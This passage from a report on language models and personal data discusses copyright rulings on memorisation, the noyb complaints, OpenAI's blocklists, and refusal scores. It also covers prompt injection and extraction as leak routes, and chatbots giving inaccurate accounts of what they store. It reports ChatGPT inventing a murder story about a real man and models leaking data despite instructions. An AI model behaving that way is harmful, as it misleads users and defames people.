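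A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a comparable claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. The court still had to decide whether the company had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had.

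The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they rested on different facts. In the Munich case, the lyrics came out almost word for word, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that the weights held no copies. Both rulings came from courts of first instance. The Munich judgment was not final when issued, and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

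In the United States, two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, and both noted how little the plaintiffs had shown about outputs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert used prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data but could not get more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, a novel that Llama 3.1 70B had hardly memorized in the study of 200 books. The evidence could have looked very different if J.K. Rowling had sued over *Harry Potter*.

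In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and the judge noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. He said the case would have been different if such copies had reached users. Output controls therefore helped Anthropic, but they would not help a developer in the same way under the first part of the EDPB's test, which concerns what someone could extract directly from the weights.

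None of these rulings decides whether a model holds personal data, because copyright protects an author's expression, while data protection law covers information about people. A model can disclose a patient's diagnosis in its own words without copying anyone's expression, and it may infringe copyright by reciting a song about the weather that reveals nothing about anyone. The legal tests also differ. Fair use depends partly on whether the use harms the market for a work, and a phone number has no such market. A court can also find that a developer was allowed to copy a book without deciding whether the developer had a lawful basis for using the personal details inside.

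Evidence from copyright cases can still matter to a data protection authority. Once a court has found that ordinary prompts make a model output memorized lyrics, the developer can hardly claim that the model stores no training text. The authority would still need separate evidence about personal data.

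## Mistakes in compliance work and in users' expectations

Showing how a chatbot replies is much easier than showing what data its developer holds, so companies may answer questions about the data with evidence about the replies. Users make a similar mistake when they take a chatbot's refusal to reveal personal information as a sign of how the company treats their messages.

### Blocking a name instead of deleting data

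In April 2024, the campaign group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block it on certain prompts. noyb objected that the false date would remain in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it discloses.

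noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does have three sons and his home town is Trondheim, as the reply said. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), OpenAI answered his objection with a template.

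ChatGPT later began searching the web when users asked about people, and it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model and that only retraining would be certain to remove it. But the new replies don't show whether the story was ever in the weights. A model can generate a false crime story from patterns in news reports, and it could have memorized the true details in it or guessed them.

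Searching the training data for Holmen's name and testing the model many times with web search and blocks turned off would provide better evidence. If the model mentioned three sons and Trondheim far more often for him than for invented Norwegian names, it had probably memorized something about him. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model until its answers about Holmen were accurate. Fine-tuning has the same weakness as blocking, because it changes the model's replies without showing what the weights contain.

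Neither complaint had led to a decision when noyb last updated its records. noyb's log of the first case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority tried conciliation and that the case had reached Ireland's DPC by January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending in October 2026. The DPC also took over the Norwegian case, which noyb listed as pending in early 2026. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in a separate case, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

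*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, examines OpenAI's blocking in more detail. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI first verifies that the information is about them and checks whether the model outputs it. The company may then try fine-tuning. If it cannot correct the error, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering prompts or giving replies that contain them. When someone asks for deletion, OpenAI blocks the details and filters them out of future training runs.

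OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reverse a model's training, partly because models do not "contain or store copies" of what they learned from. That claim about copies is wrong as a general statement, because Nasr and colleagues had extracted word-for-word training text from both models. OpenAI also gave the sound reason that a record's influence is spread across many weights and no index shows where.

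The regulators accepted that blocking may sometimes be the only workable alternative to correction. But they found that OpenAI blocks information only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, so someone with a common name may get neither a deletion nor a block. They concluded that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate ways to correct or delete their data in the two models, which it has since retired. The federal regulator considers the problem conditionally resolved because of newer measures, including a tool that masks personal details before training.

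The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint in which a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI searched its training data for the person's verified email address and did not find it. This result is more relevant than a refusal because it is evidence about the data itself. But OpenAI acknowledged that such a search cannot find everything about a person, and a document might give their name and illness without their email address. OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training, and the Commission closed the case after hearing no further objection.

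### Refusal scores and consent

OpenAI told the Canadian investigators that, in an internal evaluation, GPT-3.5 was 98% effective at blocking private or sensitive information and GPT-4 was 100% effective. It gave them nothing to corroborate the figures and did not let them examine its systems. It also had not measured whether the models would disclose opinions or rumors about people, which can be personal information under Canadian law.

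OpenAI offered the scores as evidence that its models disclosed little, which is roughly what such a test measures. They would be poor evidence that the models were anonymous, because the European legal test for anonymity also considers what someone could extract from the weights. Even for typed requests, a model that refuses 98% of the time gives an attacker about an even chance of getting an answer within 35 independent tries, and a score of 100% means little without the number of tests.

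The masking tool is more relevant to what the weights contain. OpenAI reported that the tool found 98–99% of the personal details in a public benchmark and wrongly flagged 3–6% of other text. OpenAI had first fine-tuned it on a small part of that benchmark, so the tool might do worse on unfamiliar text. If a training set contained a billion personal details, a tool that missed 1–2% of them would leave 10 to 20 million in the data.

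The regulators disagreed about whether refusal training could help OpenAI meet consent requirements. The federal regulator accepted that the company may rely on implied consent to train on public web pages if it greatly reduces the risk to privacy, and it counted refusals among the measures that do so. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators disagreed because refusals cannot replace consent under their laws, which require either that people gave their information for training or that the company notified them and let them decline.

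### Instructions instead of permissions

Companies can make a similar mistake with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its assistant keeps each department's records separate, and demonstrates this by asking it about another department's patient. The assistant declines because of an instruction in its system prompt, but the patient's record may still have been in the model's input, as with Tom's salary.

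OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns developers in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications not to use the system prompt as a security control. The MAGPIE tests support this, since models leaked information despite explicit instructions not to share it.

The hospital should instead ask to see what the software retrieves when someone logs in with a restricted account and asks about that patient.

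### What users believe

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health*. Some participants wrongly believed that the health privacy rules that bind a licensed therapist also protected what they told a chatbot. Participants also confused the chatbot's apparent empathy with accountability. A polite refusal to discuss someone else's health could strengthen that impression, although the study did not test this.

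An earlier study, *“It's a Fair Game”* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), interviewed 19 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT. It found that misunderstanding how the systems work limited users' awareness of the risks, and that humanlike conversation encouraged them to disclose more. Samples this small can reveal misunderstandings but cannot show how common they are.

Professionals who know the risks may take them anyway. Cisco's *2025 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* surveyed about 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries. Nearly two-thirds worried about accidentally sharing sensitive information through generative AI, yet nearly half admitted entering employees' personal details or other nonpublic data into it.

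Users' settings do not reliably reflect what they want. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that, by October 2023, only a negligible number of users in Canada had opted out of having their chats used for training. The regulators replied that many users probably did not know about the practice. OpenAI showed its notice only once, and people without an account saw it only after sending their first message. Until April 2024, users who opted out through their account settings also lost their chat history.

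### A chatbot's statements about its own data

Users sometimes ask a chatbot whether it keeps what they type. Loomba and Leong (2026), of the law firm ZwillGen, distinguish three things people call an AI system's memory in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*: what the model learned in training, what is in its input now, and what the application saves for later. Chatting with a model almost never changes its weights directly, so the reply "I don't store our conversation" may be true of the weights but false of the application.

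When a user asks a chatbot what happens to their data, the model generates its reply from its weights and its input, which do not normally include the company's server logs, its backups or a list of the chats it has chosen for training. The reply may repeat a privacy policy from the training data that may since have changed. If a user asks a chatbot to forget something and it answers "Done", any saved note disappears only if the software deletes it.

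A 2025 court order shows how such a statement can become false without any change to the model. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. In May, a US magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. A model trained before then could have kept giving users the 30-day limit. The obligation to preserve new chats ended on September 26, but OpenAI said it would still keep a limited set of data from April to September.

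Even without a court order, different copies of a chat can have different deletion dates. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it keeps chats selected for training for up to three years, after filtering out personal identifiers and separating the chats from users' accounts. Users still have more control over saved chats and notes than over anything in a model's weights. Loomba and Leong note that an application typically keeps these in storage that staff can search, where a particular record is easier to find, correct and delete.

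### Exposure without a failed refusal

In July 2025, *Fast Company* reported that nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google searches. Users had created links to their chats and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, and some may not have realized what this meant. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. As with the Grok chats described earlier, people could read these conversations without asking the model for anything.

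Chats can also pass to a new owner when a company fails. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company planned to sell its assets and argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data. The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected, saying the company had promised users that it would never sell their data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

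Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the proposed sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts and that an anonymous bidder had offered $10 million. Constantin reported that the chats of 2.1 million minors were also up for auction. At the end of October, the judge only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, but the court later ordered one to review any sale of user data.

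In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The objections and the court's scrutiny may have helped protect those minors. Whether the characters would discuss private matters did not affect who would own the records.

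Attackers can also bypass the chatbot and target the company's other software. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, *eSecurity Planet* reported. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations or model weights. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty program, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Customers' personal details need protection in business systems, such as billing, as well as in the model.

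### Limits that providers offer

Some providers limit what they keep and what they train on. ChatGPT users can turn off training on their chats or use temporary chats, which OpenAI does not train on. Business customers can get stronger terms. OpenAI said the 2025 preservation order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers who used its zero-data-retention service.

If a provider never stores a message, nobody can later find it in a search engine or buy it at a bankruptcy auction. A promise not to misuse stored messages is weaker because it depends on the company's conduct and, as with Character.AI, on how a court reads its policies. But zero retention does not stop an assistant from sending a document to an attacker during a task.

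Default settings matter because most people don't change them. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI, by using ChatGPT chats for training unless users opted out, had broken a provincial rule requiring the most private setting by default. OpenAI argued that the rule did not apply to uses of data within the company.

### Questions for buyers and users

A buyer should ask for answers in the contract, with technical evidence where possible. An individual user can look for them in the provider's settings and privacy policy.

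| Question | Leak route | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you train on what we type or upload? | Memorization and extraction | No, or only if we turn it on |
| If you fine-tune on our records, what limits anyone's ability to tell whose records you used? | Membership inference | A differential privacy guarantee with a small ε that treats each person as one record |
| Does the software check permissions before it gives documents to the model? | Retrieval | Records of what it retrieved for a restricted test account |
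| Can outsiders put text in the assistant's input, and where can the assistant send data? | Prompt injection | A list of both, with unneeded channels blocked |
| How long do you keep our chats, including those we delete? | Logs | A period for each kind of copy, with any legal exceptions |
| Can we see and delete the notes that the application saves about us? | Memory features | A complete list, with deletion from storage |
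| Who can open a shared chat? | Shared links | Only named people, with search engines excluded |
| What happens to our data if someone buys the company or it fails? | Sale or bankruptcy | Deletion, or no transfer without our consent |
| Which suppliers hold our contact and account details? | Business systems | A list of suppliers and what each one can see |
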